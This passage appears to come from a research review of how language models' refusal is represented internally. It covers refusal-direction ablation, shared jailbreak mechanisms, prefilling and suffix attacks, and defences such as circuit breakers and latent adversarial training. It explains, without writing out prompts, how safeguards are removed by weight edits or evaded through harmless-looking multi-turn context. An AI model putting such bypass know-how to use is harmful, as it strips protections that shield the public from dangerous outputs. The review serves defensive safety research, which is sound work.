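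That inference is doubtful because a linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, which measures the activation along a single direction. The gap between 0.73 and 0.85 shows that the difference-in-means method missed a direction that predicts refusal better, not that refusal requires several directions. Seventy requests is also a small sample for this comparison.

The attempts to change whether the model refused are more informative. Adding the direction that separated refused from accepted requests never restored refusal under the strong attack. Adding the harm direction throughout the text restored refusal for 83% of harmful requests in the best case, but also made the model refuse 40% of harmless ones. Disabling any single attention head left refusal intact. On this evidence, none of the candidate directions selectively controlled refusal.

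In another experiment, Kwon took the difference between the model's average internal states when refusing and when complying, and added it during the early part of the reply. This restored refusal for about 74% of new harmful requests, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. Kwon describes the difference as a full multidimensional state, but it appears to be a single averaged vector. If so, one direction can be fairly selective after all, as long as it comes from the right part of the reply and is added only there.

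Most of these experiments used small models. In one of them, SmolLM2-1.7B, the probe was no better than the best single direction, unlike in the others. That model also had the lowest refusal rate before any attack, refusing only 63% of harmful requests. Kwon suggests that weakly enforced refusal may need a simpler internal mechanism, but did not test this.

### Are newer models harder to ablate?

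If developers had learned to spread refusal over more directions, newer models should be harder to strip of it. The author of one removal tool has said that ablating directions increasingly fails on recent models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this by comparing an older and a newer release in five pairs of open-weight models. ("Abliteration" is a popular name for permanently removing refusal by editing a model's weights.)

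Young edited each model with several methods that remove refusal directions, and with another that estimates no direction and instead adjusts the weights until the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones. Every method had the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how much it could change the first token of replies to harmless requests. An automated judge then counted how many of 972 held-out harmful prompts the edited models still refused.

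The table shows how much more the newer model in each pair refused than the older one, in percentage points. A negative number means the newer model refused less.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based removal | After optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
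| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Newer models were not consistently harder to edit. The OLMo pair fits the tool author's account best. Before editing, the two models refused almost equally often, but the newer one kept far more of its refusals after direction-based removal. Optimisation-based removal worked about equally well on both. Young mentions more varied refusal openings, the mechanism Labunets studied, as a possible explanation, but did not measure whether the newer OLMo represents refusal in more dimensions.

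Young's results for individual methods are also evidence against a simple relationship between the number of directions removed and success. On the newer OLMo, a method that removed four directions left 41.7% of the prompts refused, compared with 65.0% and 68.3% for the two methods that removed one. But on the newer large Qwen model, the four-direction method left 38.0% refused, while one of the single-direction methods left 14.0%. The methods also differ in other ways, and how they remove a direction may matter more than how many they remove.

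Random variation could account for many of the differences between releases. Young optimised each of the larger models only once per method. When Young reran the smallest pair with a different random seed, the remaining refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14.2-point difference after optimisation-based removal disappeared. The OLMo increase after direction-based removal was the only difference between releases that exceeded the estimated variation under both of Young's ways of modelling it.

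Gemma's small increase after direction-based removal came entirely from 200 prompts about malicious code that Young had compiled. The newer model kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one on those prompts and 6.8 points less on the public ones. No person checked the judge's labels on the edited models. The releases in each pair also differ in size, architecture and training. In the Gemma and OLMo models, part of a removed direction can return through a later step in the same layer, which makes direction-based edits incomplete for reasons unrelated to safety training.

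The results also come from a limited search, and an attacker could do better. After Young's most effective edit, the newer large Qwen model still refused 14.0% of the prompts, whereas a version published by someone else refused 1.4%. Young therefore warns that the comparison can't show whether newer models spread refusal over more dimensions.

### Losing a safeguard and having many jailbreaks

All these experiments count ways to remove a safeguard, not ways to trigger a harmful behaviour. We can't tell from the refusal direction where a model stores its ability to give dangerous answers, or how many kinds of request would draw on that ability without the safeguard.

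Ablation also requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. They can only send text, and the number of texts that defeat a safeguard can be large or small regardless of how many directions carry it. For example, a toy model that refuses whenever its activation along a single direction exceeds a threshold could have millions of jailbreaks, or none if no prompt can push a harmful request below the threshold.

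A safeguard that depends on one direction is a single point of failure. Anyone with the weights may need only one edit to disable it. Many different prompts might also weaken the same component, though ablation alone can't show whether real jailbreaks do this. If they do, the minimum cut has size one however many jailbreaks there are, which could also help a developer, who might need to protect only that component.

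The number of refusal directions has another drawback as a test of the claim that failures with more routes resist patching. The claim compares different failures in the same model, such as helping with weapons and helping with hacking. If one direction carries most safety refusals, as the results of Arditi and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues suggest for the models they tested, both failures depend on the same safeguard and get the same count, so the count can't explain why one is harder to patch than the other.

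## Whether different jailbreaks work through the same internal change

Ablation shows that refusal can depend on very few directions, but it doesn't show whether real jailbreaks act on them. If a role-play story and a string of machine-generated characters both weaken the same internal signal, a developer may be able to stop both by protecting that signal, whereas jailbreaks that work in different ways may need separate fixes.

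### Three tests of a shared mechanism

Researchers have compared the internal changes that jailbreaks cause, tried to undo one jailbreak with a correction taken from another, and tried to predict which attempts of an unfamiliar type will succeed. The toy model, which refuses any request whose activation has a component above 5 along r = (0.6, 0.8), shows how these tests work and why they can give different results. Jailbreak A moves a harmful request's activation from (4, 7) to (−2, 4), and jailbreak B moves it to (2, 1). Both succeed by lowering the component along r from 8 to 2.

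The similarity test compares the two changes, which are (−6, −3) for A and (−2, −6) for B. Their cosine similarity is

(6 × 2 + 3 × 6) ÷ (√45 × √40) ≈ 0.71.

In the correction test, researchers subtract the change that A causes from the activation under B. This gives (2, 1) − (−6, −3) = (8, 4), with a component of 8, so the model refuses again.

For the prediction test, researchers train a classifier to tell A's successes from its failures, then test it on B. The classifier might learn that attempts succeed when the first entry is negative. That rule classifies (−2, 4) correctly but (2, 1) incorrectly, even though both jailbreaks succeed by lowering the same component. Failing the prediction test therefore doesn't rule out a shared mechanism.

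Passing the correction test also doesn't prove that different jailbreaks work through the same internal change. A strong enough push towards refusal could make a model refuse regardless of what had led it to comply, much as aspirin relieves headaches with different causes.

### One jailbreak's correction often stops another

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) provides the best evidence for a shared mechanism. The study used 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, it recorded a model's middle-layer activation at the end of the request, with and without the jailbreak, then averaged the difference over 282 requests to get a "jailbreak vector" for that type.

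On four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak, the jailbreak vectors had average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Ball and colleagues also compared these vectors with one for happiness and one for translation into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak. Both were much less similar to them, so the overlap is not just a general tendency of activations to point the same way.

They then collected 20 successful examples of each type and subtracted one vector at a time while the model answered. The table shows the percentage of these jailbreaks that still worked, averaged over all the types tested on that model.

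| Source of the subtracted vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated suffix | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Request for a poem | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| Villainous persona | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Request for a titled encyclopaedia article | 13.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Random vector of the same length | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |

A correction vector derived from meaningless suffixes stopped every persona, poem and style jailbreak tested on three models. Random vectors also stopped at least a third of the jailbreaks on most models, but sometimes by making the model's answers irrelevant to the question, whereas the jailbreak vectors usually led to a plain refusal.

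Three Llama models with stronger safety training gave similar results, though only two or three jailbreaks worked on them often enough to test. On Llama 2 13B, each of two vectors stopped all 37 successful jailbreak examples, while 80% still worked with a random vector.

These corrections may have worked partly by pushing the models towards refusing everything. Subtracting the vectors worked best on Qwen, and it also lowered Qwen's score on the MMLU knowledge test by 16 percentage points, compared with at most 2.8 for the Vicuna and MPT models. Ball and colleagues left other benchmarks to future work, so we don't know how many harmless requests the corrected models would refuse. The number could be high, since Joad and colleagues found that adding almost any refusal direction strongly enough makes a model refuse nearly everything.

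The reverse experiment is less open to this objection. Adding a jailbreak vector to an ordinary harmful request made the model comply much more often than adding a random vector did, so the vectors seem to capture part of what makes the jailbreaks work.

### A weaker signal of harm

To find what the vectors have in common, Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by comparing activations for harmful requests with activations for harmless rewrites of them. On nearly all the models, effective jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the request less similar to this direction. The researchers describe this as reducing the model's perception of harm.

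They then removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the correction test. The share of jailbreaks that survived rose from 2% to 48% on Vicuna 13B and from 0% to 58% on Llama 2 13B, so much of the correction had come from restoring the harm signal. But the reduced vectors still corrected more jailbreaks than random vectors did, and they remained almost as similar to one another as before. On MPT 7B, the share that survived rose only from 5% to 7%, so what the jailbreaks have in common on that model is mostly something other than the harmfulness direction.

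The size of the drop in the harm signal also poorly predicts whether a jailbreak works. Poems caused one of the largest drops but worked for only 33% of requests on Vicuna 13B. A persona jailbreak caused a much smaller drop on Qwen and worked for 96%.

The direction may not measure harm. Adding it makes models refuse harmless requests, as adding a refusal direction does, and activations at the end of a request may already reflect the decision to refuse. Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over the whole request and reached similar conclusions, but the drop was smaller on most models. In some cases where a model appears not to recognise harm, it may recognise it but fail to refuse.

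Different types of jailbreak also change the activation in different ways. In the 2024 preprint of *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, the same researchers plotted the activation changes and found that they cluster by jailbreak type. Even the machine-generated suffixes, which differ from request to request, formed a cluster. These clusters are compatible with a shared component, since A and B in the toy model share one and still move the activation to different places.

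### Predicting success on an unfamiliar attack

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests on five open models and trained probes to predict, from the model's activations on the prompt, whether each attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks, which can learn more complicated rules.

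On types of attack they had been trained on, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better only on a Mistral model without explicit safety training. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

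Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models. Steering with the small neural networks altered compliance more than steering with linear probes, with little loss in MMLU score, and they infer that the useful features are non-linear. This is plausible, but the linear method added the same vector every time, whereas the neural-network method adjusted each activation repeatedly until the probe's prediction changed. Some of the neural-network method's advantage may come from tailoring the change to each case.

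The probes may also have had too few successes to learn from. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best attack worked for 14% of requests, or about 42 out of 300, and the median attack worked for 2%, or about six. On the Mistral model, the median was 26%. Having more successes to learn from could explain why the probes transferred better there, but so could weaker safety training.

### Do the two results conflict?

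The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Ball and colleagues asked what a jailbreak changes on average, while Kirch and colleagues asked what separates successful jailbreak attempts from failed ones. Every attempt in a Kirch comparison contains a jailbreak. If all 35 attacks lowered the same signal in successful and failed attempts alike, that signal would not help tell them apart. The outcome would depend on smaller differences, such as how the attack fits the request, and these could easily vary between attacks.

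In Ball and colleagues' data, a larger drop in the harm signal also did not reliably mean a higher success rate. Both studies therefore suggest that the drop is a poor predictor of which jailbreaks will work.

The choice of attacks may explain some of the remaining difference. Ball and colleagues left out two text encodings and all multi-turn attacks, and they warn that many-shot jailbreaking may work differently. Kirch and colleagues included many-shot attacks and disguised spellings. An encoding is the most obvious candidate for a separate mechanism, because a model might not represent the encoded request as harmful.

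Kirch and colleagues accept that there may be universal features their probes can't detect. Their result is good evidence against a simple signal that predicts success for every attack, but weak evidence that every attack needs its own patch. A patch only has to stop the attack, and the correction test comes much closer to measuring whether that happens.

### Recognising an attack without knowing whether it worked

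Detecting an attack on a model is easier than predicting whether it will succeed. *MechAudit-40* (Guo, Shi et al., 2026) tested 40 attacks on five open models, including jailbreaks, hidden instructions and tampering with training data. Its detector examines activations throughout the model before the model answers. It caught 81.1% of attempts using an attack it had not trained on, while flagging 0.70% of harmless inputs. It still caught 78.1% when the researchers held out a whole category of attacks.

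An alarm here counts as correct if the input was an attack, whether or not the attack worked, so this result does not necessarily contradict Kirch and colleagues, although it seems to. Guo and colleagues found that the size of the internal change did not show whether an attack had worked, since a harmless change of format could also cause a large change. Part of the detector also flags anything that differs enough from normal inputs, so it can catch two attacks that have nothing else in common.

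In another experiment, they used the pattern of change across layers to sort unfamiliar attacks into eight categories and were right 82.5% of the time, so different categories evidently leave different traces. But the attacks' success and refusal rates alone gave 85.0%, so the internal measurements added nothing to the sorting. A shared trace is useful for defence only if attackers can't easily avoid leaving it, and none of these attackers tried to evade the detector.

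### Safety training that acts on the first few words

Several attacks may share a weakness in the reply instead of in how the model reads the request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answer. They compared models before and after that training using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At each position in the answer, it is

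D = sum over tokens t of p(t) × log[p(t) ÷ q(t)],

where p and q are the next-token probabilities after and before safety training. If the original model begins with an agreeable word 90% of the time and an apology 10% of the time, while the trained one does so 5% and 95% of the time, D is about 2. If safety training changed nothing at that position, D is zero.

Qi and colleagues found that, in both Llama and Gemma, the trained model diverged greatly from the original over the first few tokens of harmful answers and much less afterwards. Once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model continues it much as the original would.

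Opening a response with a refusal can make an unsafe model look safe. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. When the researchers made it begin with one of several short refusals, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. Training can therefore reach a low rate of harmful answers just by making such openings likely. It seldom corrects this shortcut, because it rarely includes examples that begin to help with a harmful request and then refuse. People rarely write such examples, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces them.

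This one weakness helps explain four kinds of attack:

- Prefilling attacks write the opening of the reply. As the researchers supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.
- Machine-generated suffixes usually come from a search for text that makes an agreeable opening likely.
- Repeated sampling gives the model many chances to begin with something other than a refusal.
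- Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the first few tokens most. Six training steps raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Qi and colleagues also trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made the models more resistant to some common attacks. This experiment is better evidence of a shared weakness than the divergence alone, because it changes the suspected cause instead of only measuring it.

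However, almost any successful jailbreak has to get past the opening refusal. The explanation shows where the attacks converge, but not why a persona or a translation makes the model begin its answer differently. A defence that detects harm later in the answer could work against attacks with several different causes.

Models seem to have the information for such a defence. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into a partly written answer, and reports that this reveals an internal signal of harm, which becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. Researchers are still studying the weakness. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current models as shallowly aligned, though it cites Qi and colleagues' 2024 work for this, and proposes having the model assess the request before it decides how to answer.

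### Jailbreaks that carry over to other models

A jailbreak made for one model often works on another, which suggests it exploits something more general than a quirk of one model's weights. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models with 33 jailbreak strategies and 313 harmful requests. They measured how strongly each jailbreak worked on one model and whether it worked at least once in ten attempts on another.

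They also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 prompts with the closest activations in each model, then calculated how much the two lists overlapped. Among the 380 ordered pairs of models, jailbreak strength on one model always predicted success on the other fairly well when the overlap was high. When the overlap was low, how well it predicted success varied from pair to pair.

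Angell and colleagues then increased the similarity by training one model on another's answers to harmless instructions. In one pair, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model then worked more often on the model it had imitated. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit representations that models share.

That is good evidence that a given jailbreak exploits the same weakness in different models, but not that different jailbreaks share a weakness. Each of the 33 strategies could exploit a separate flaw, and every pair of similar models could have all 33 flaws in common.

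A study of a single attack family reveals more about the mechanism. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues automatically generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and tested them on requests they were not designed for. For each combination of suffix and request, they measured the "push", or how far the suffix lowered the activation's component along the refusal direction.

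Jailbreaks with a larger push were more likely to succeed on every model. With the other measures at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger went with odds of success about 3 times as high on Llama 3.2 and 37 times as high on Llama 2. The size of the push was the strongest predictor on three models, but on Vicuna, how strongly the original request activated the refusal direction mattered more. Changes perpendicular to the refusal direction mattered less, and they helped on some models and hindered on others.

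Ball, Hasrati and colleagues also changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. At the best setting, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but the strongest settings lowered it. The push therefore seems to contribute to success, though the small gain suggests that much else matters too. These results cover only one kind of attack, so Coalson and Hong's report that six different attacks weakened the same refusal direction is more relevant to comparing different types.

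### Images that switch off refusal

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can add an image without changing the words. Even a blank image can make such a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that the models still detect the harm in these cases but fail to refuse.

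They found that activations for harmless requests, refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks formed three separate groups. Many harmful answers also contained warnings about danger or illegality. Despite the apparent conflict, these findings can fit Ball and colleagues' account of a weaker harm signal, because a signal can weaken without disappearing. The separation also doesn't prove that the model represents harm, since harmless and harmful requests differ in topic and the model could be representing only that.

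The intervention is stronger evidence. Wei, Li and colleagues computed a jailbreak direction from 50 successful and 50 refused examples. When an image shifted the activation far enough along that direction, they removed that part of the shift. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this reduced the success rates of five other image-based attacks from 64–85% to 9–15%. Scores on two of three tests of ordinary ability did not change, and the third fell by half a point out of 32. Adding the direction to refused harmful requests turned 68–80% of them into jailbreaks.

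One correction therefore stopped several image attacks with little damage to normal use. It worked less well on LLaVA when the text was innocuous and only the image conveyed the harm. In that case 35% of attacks still succeeded, compared with less than 13% on two other models. All these attacks add an image, so they may share a mechanism that text-only jailbreaks lack. The defence does not cover text-only attacks.

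### A correlation from four successes

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) propose that successful jailbreaks send a model's computation along different paths. They graphed how internal features influence one another in Llama-2-7B-Chat for a harmless prompt and for an attack. The amount of rerouting between the two graphs correlated with attack success (r = 0.461).

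This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. It comes from 30 pairs of prompts on one old model, and only four attacks succeeded, all of which moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one. The 16 persona, prefix and other direct attacks all failed, so the data can't show whether successful attacks of those types would involve the same kind of rerouting.

Rerouting may also be a result of compliance rather than its cause, because a model computes something different when it answers a question than when it refuses. Wagle and colleagues switched off the three most strongly activated new features in each of the four successful attacks, and the model never went back to refusing. They then tested 500 more pairs with unrelated topics, but the measure was zero for every pair because the two graphs shared no paths. The larger sample therefore neither confirms nor refutes the correlation.

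### How much overlap there is

The evidence that different jailbreaks work through the same internal change is strongest for personas, style instructions and machine-generated suffixes. On several models released in 2023 or 2024, all with at most 14 billion parameters, a correction taken from one of these types stopped the others. The evidence is about as strong for attacks that add an image, though it comes from a separate set of models. Nobody has shown the same for text encodings or long conversations, or tested the larger models behind commercial chatbots.

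Even attacks that overlap do not work entirely through the part they share. On Vicuna 13B, the correction still stopped just over half of the jailbreaks after the harmfulness direction was removed from it. A developer who protected only that direction might stop most current attacks and then face new ones that work through whatever else the vectors have in common.

A correlation between jailbreaks and a weaker refusal signal isn't enough to determine how many fixes a developer needs. The weaker signal might cause the model to comply, or it might only be a late effect of earlier computation that each attack changes in its own way. If it is the cause, training a model to keep the signal strong should also stop types of attack that weren't in the training. If it is only an effect, attackers should be able to get harmful answers while the signal stays strong.

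## Circuit breakers and other fixes applied to internal representations

Developers can also use a defence called a circuit breaker to try to stop a jailbreak after it has got past a model's refusal. However an attacker disguises a request for malware, the model still has to write malware, and its activations while it does so may look much the same every time. If they do, developers could train the model to stop producing a usable answer whenever it enters that internal state. This one fix would then block every route leading there, including routes that nobody has found.

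*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the activations behind a harmful output do not depend on which attack elicited it. Developers would therefore need to cover only a limited set of harmful outputs instead of an endless set of inputs. In a graph of exploit routes, this puts the fix just before the failure, where the minimum cut might be a single point. The fix fails if an attack can get a harmful answer without producing the targeted activations, or can produce them in a form the training did not cover.

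### How representation rerouting works

Zou and colleagues' method, representation rerouting, fine-tunes a copy of the model on two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers. The retain set contains text on which the copy should behave as the original does, such as ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound alarming. For Llama-3, the researchers also added refusals to the retain set so that the copy would keep refusing.

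A model that refuses well rarely enters the harmful state, so that state is hard to train on. The researchers therefore deleted the harmful requests from the circuit breaker set and kept the answers. The copy being trained then processes the kind of text it would write if its refusal had failed.

At each training step, both models read examples from the two sets. Write a and b for the activations of the original and the copy on a harmful answer, and a′ and b′ for their activations on text from the retain set. Training adjusts the copy to reduce

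L = c₁ × max(0, cos(a, b)) + c₂ × ‖a′ − b′‖.

The term with c₁ is the rerouting loss. Suppose the original's activation on a harmful answer is (3, 4). If the copy's is (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24/25, so the loss is 0.96. If training moves the copy's activation to (4, −3), the two are perpendicular and the loss is zero. Moving it further, to (−3, −4), would make the cosine −1, but the loss would still be zero, so this term does not push the activations past a right angle.

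The term with c₂ is the retain loss, the distance between the original model's activations and the copy's on text where the activations should stay the same. If the original's activation is (2, 1) and the copy's is (2.3, 1.4), the loss is 0.5. It is zero only when the activations match exactly.

During training, c₁ falls to half its starting value while c₂ rises from zero to the same level. Training therefore concentrates on disrupting the harmful state at first, then puts increasing weight on preserving everything else. The rerouting loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead of the harmful answer, and people who tested the finished model often got gibberish.

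### Results against single prompts

Zou and colleagues compared rerouting with ordinary safety training on two small models. For Mistral-7B, they also tested a version that other researchers had adversarially trained against machine-generated suffixes. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

| Attack | Mistral, original | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral, rerouted | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, rerouted |
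|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated suffix | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Rewriting by another model | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilled opening | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Altered input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Activations steered away from refusal | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

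One of the ten tests is a plain request with no attack. Leaving it out raises the average for the rerouted Llama-3 slightly, to 4.1%.

Adversarial training worked best against the suffixes used in training, but it left the rewriting attack almost as effective as before. Rerouting worked a little less well against suffixes and much better against most other attacks, even though it was not trained against any particular attack. This is strong evidence that one fix can close many exploit routes when each tactic counts as a separate route.

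Rerouting only slightly lowered Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, from 8.05 to 8.00, whereas adversarial training had lowered Mistral's from 7.60 to 6.00. However, the rerouted Llama-3 refused 6.2% of ordinary chats, up from 2.2%.

Zou and colleagues also trained a separate circuit breaker on each of six categories of harm. Each one worked well on its own category, but its effect on another category depended largely on how similar the two were. A circuit breaker trained on cybercrime carried over to other categories less well than one trained on a broader category of illegal activity. So the model doesn't seem to have a single internal state for all harmful content. Even if one fix stopped every tactic for eliciting one kind of content, a developer would still have to cover the other kinds.

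Detecting the harmful state worked nearly as well as disrupting it. The researchers trained a small neural network on the same two sets of text, ran it on every token of an answer, and replaced the answer with a refusal if it flagged any token. In five of the tests on Llama-3, this reduced the average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting, at the same rate of over-refusal. Much of the protection seems to come from a signal present throughout a harmful answer. No attacker knew about the network or tried to fool it, so it might do worse in practice.

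Independent tests with suffixes were even more favourable to circuit breakers. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to generate suffixes in bulk. With 200 suffixes per request, it got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 95 of 100 test requests. After the researchers added circuit breakers to Llama-2-7B-Chat, none of the 100 requests succeeded. When they extended the test to 520 requests, ten did.

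Kumar and colleagues suspect that the suffixes that worked on those ten requests produce internal states missing from the circuit breaker's training, but they did not examine the activations. Their generator was trained using the undefended model, so one trained against the circuit breaker might succeed more often. Even so, the defence withstood 200 different suffixes on 98% of requests, which is hard to reconcile with counting each differently worded suffix as a separate route.

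### Long conversations

Circuit breakers did much worse against people than against automated attacks. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced testers for the company Scale AI and gave each up to 30 minutes to get a forbidden answer from a defended version of Llama-3-8B. Up to three people tried each of 240 requests. The researchers also ran six automated single-prompt attacks and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

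| Defence | Broken by any of six automated attacks | Broken by human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training (described below) | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Cygnet | Not tested | 70.4% |

Cygnet is a commercial model that combines circuit breakers with other controls on activations. Zou and colleagues reported that every text attack they tried on it failed.

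About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, but people also differ from automated attacks in skill and in how they adapt to replies, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the extra turns. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated results directly. Gradual escalation, obfuscation and direct requests worked against every defence they tested, so more than one kind of route remained open.

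The testers also found problems that had barely shown up in the benchmarks. One wrote that the answer to an innocent question about what doctors do could turn into gibberish, because it would eventually mention disease. After one such reply, testers usually could not recover the conversation. Another tester said they would look for an alternative to any of the defended models.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, automated a conversational attack that starts with harmless questions and escalates. It succeeded 54.2% of the time against the rerouted Llama-3, only slightly less often than against the original. In Zou and colleagues' tests, single-turn attacks on the same model succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. The two studies used different requests and graders, and the conversational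 attacker could back up and try again up to ten times. These differences probably explain some of the gap, but surely not most of it.

To find out why the circuit breaker had failed, Bullwinkel and colleagues studied five successful conversations they had carried out by hand. They took the harmful answer at the end of each conversation and ran the model on that same text after different histories. After a direct request for the forbidden content, the answer's activations moved towards those of the harmful answers in the circuit breaker set, but after the full conversation they mostly overlapped with those of harmless text in the retain set.

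The researchers also trained a small neural network to tell the two sets apart, and it correctly classified 99.9% of new examples from the rerouted model. As they restored more of the conversation, the network labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The biggest drop usually came when they restored just one earlier exchange.

This is a serious problem for the argument behind circuit breakers. The answer was identical each time, so the activations must depend on the context as well as on what the model is writing. An attacker who supplies a harmless-looking context can get the harmful text without producing the activations that the training targeted.

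The number of turns may not matter in itself. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into a single message, the network's classifications were nearly identical, and the model generally still gave the harmful answer. Multi-turn attacks and long single prompts might therefore be the same route inside the model, even though most lists of tactics separate them.

### Training against disturbed activations

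Latent adversarial training applies adversarial training to a model's activations instead of its input. It searches for the disturbance that does the most damage, so developers don't need to know in advance which internal state to target.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used much the same procedure as Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding attacks, but disturbed the activations at four layers while the model read a harmful request. They kept the activations reasonably close to normal by limiting the size of the disturbance, and helped preserve the model's abilities by training it on ordinary conversations.

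The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B as percentages. Their version of the method also included the embedding attacks themselves.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training alone | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Machine-generated suffix | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot prompt with a suffix | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |

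Ordinary refusal training accounted for much of the improvement on three attacks but made the rewriting attack more successful. Disturbing the activations during training helped against all four. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think their automated judge counted many failed attacks as successes, so the true success rates may be lower.

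Li and colleagues' testers nevertheless broke a model trained this way on three-quarters of requests, a higher rate than against rerouting. This may be because a disturbance that stays close to the activations for a single harmful request does not resemble the effect of several turns of harmless-looking conversation. Later work has varied the method without testing this explanation. For example, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes a training method based on layer-wise disturbances.

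### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the bottleneck idea. The researchers trained against one internal change and then measured several attacks. They first found that, on three models, four kinds of jailbreak shifted activations away from the refusal direction: machine-generated suffixes, rewriting by another model, evolved readable prompts and templates written by people.

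The researchers then ran each successful jailbreak but reset the component along the refusal direction to its average for the same requests without a jailbreak. This disabled nearly all the attacks without noticeably harming the quality of the models' writing. These four attacks, at least, rarely get harmful answers while the refusal signal stays at its normal strength. As with the jailbreak vectors, though, some of the effect may come from pushing the models towards refusing everything.

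Their training method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction from the model's activations on some harmful requests and trains it to refuse them anyway. The direction changes as the model learns, so the researchers recalculated it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They also trained on ordinary conversations and on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The method needed no written jailbreaks and took only about 50% more forward passes (runs of the model on a text) than ordinary fine-tuning.

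If weakening the refusal direction were the only way past a model's safeguards, protection against removal of that direction should correlate with protection against written attacks. The table compares attack success rates, in percent, for the two kinds of attack, averaging Yu and colleagues' results across the four kinds of written jailbreak.

| Model and training | Four written attacks, average | Refusal direction removed |
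|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 16.6 | 53.3 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 16.5 | 50.8 |
| Attacks on embeddings | 9.2 | 36.5 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.0 | 45.0 |
| ReFAT | 7.8 | 10.4 |
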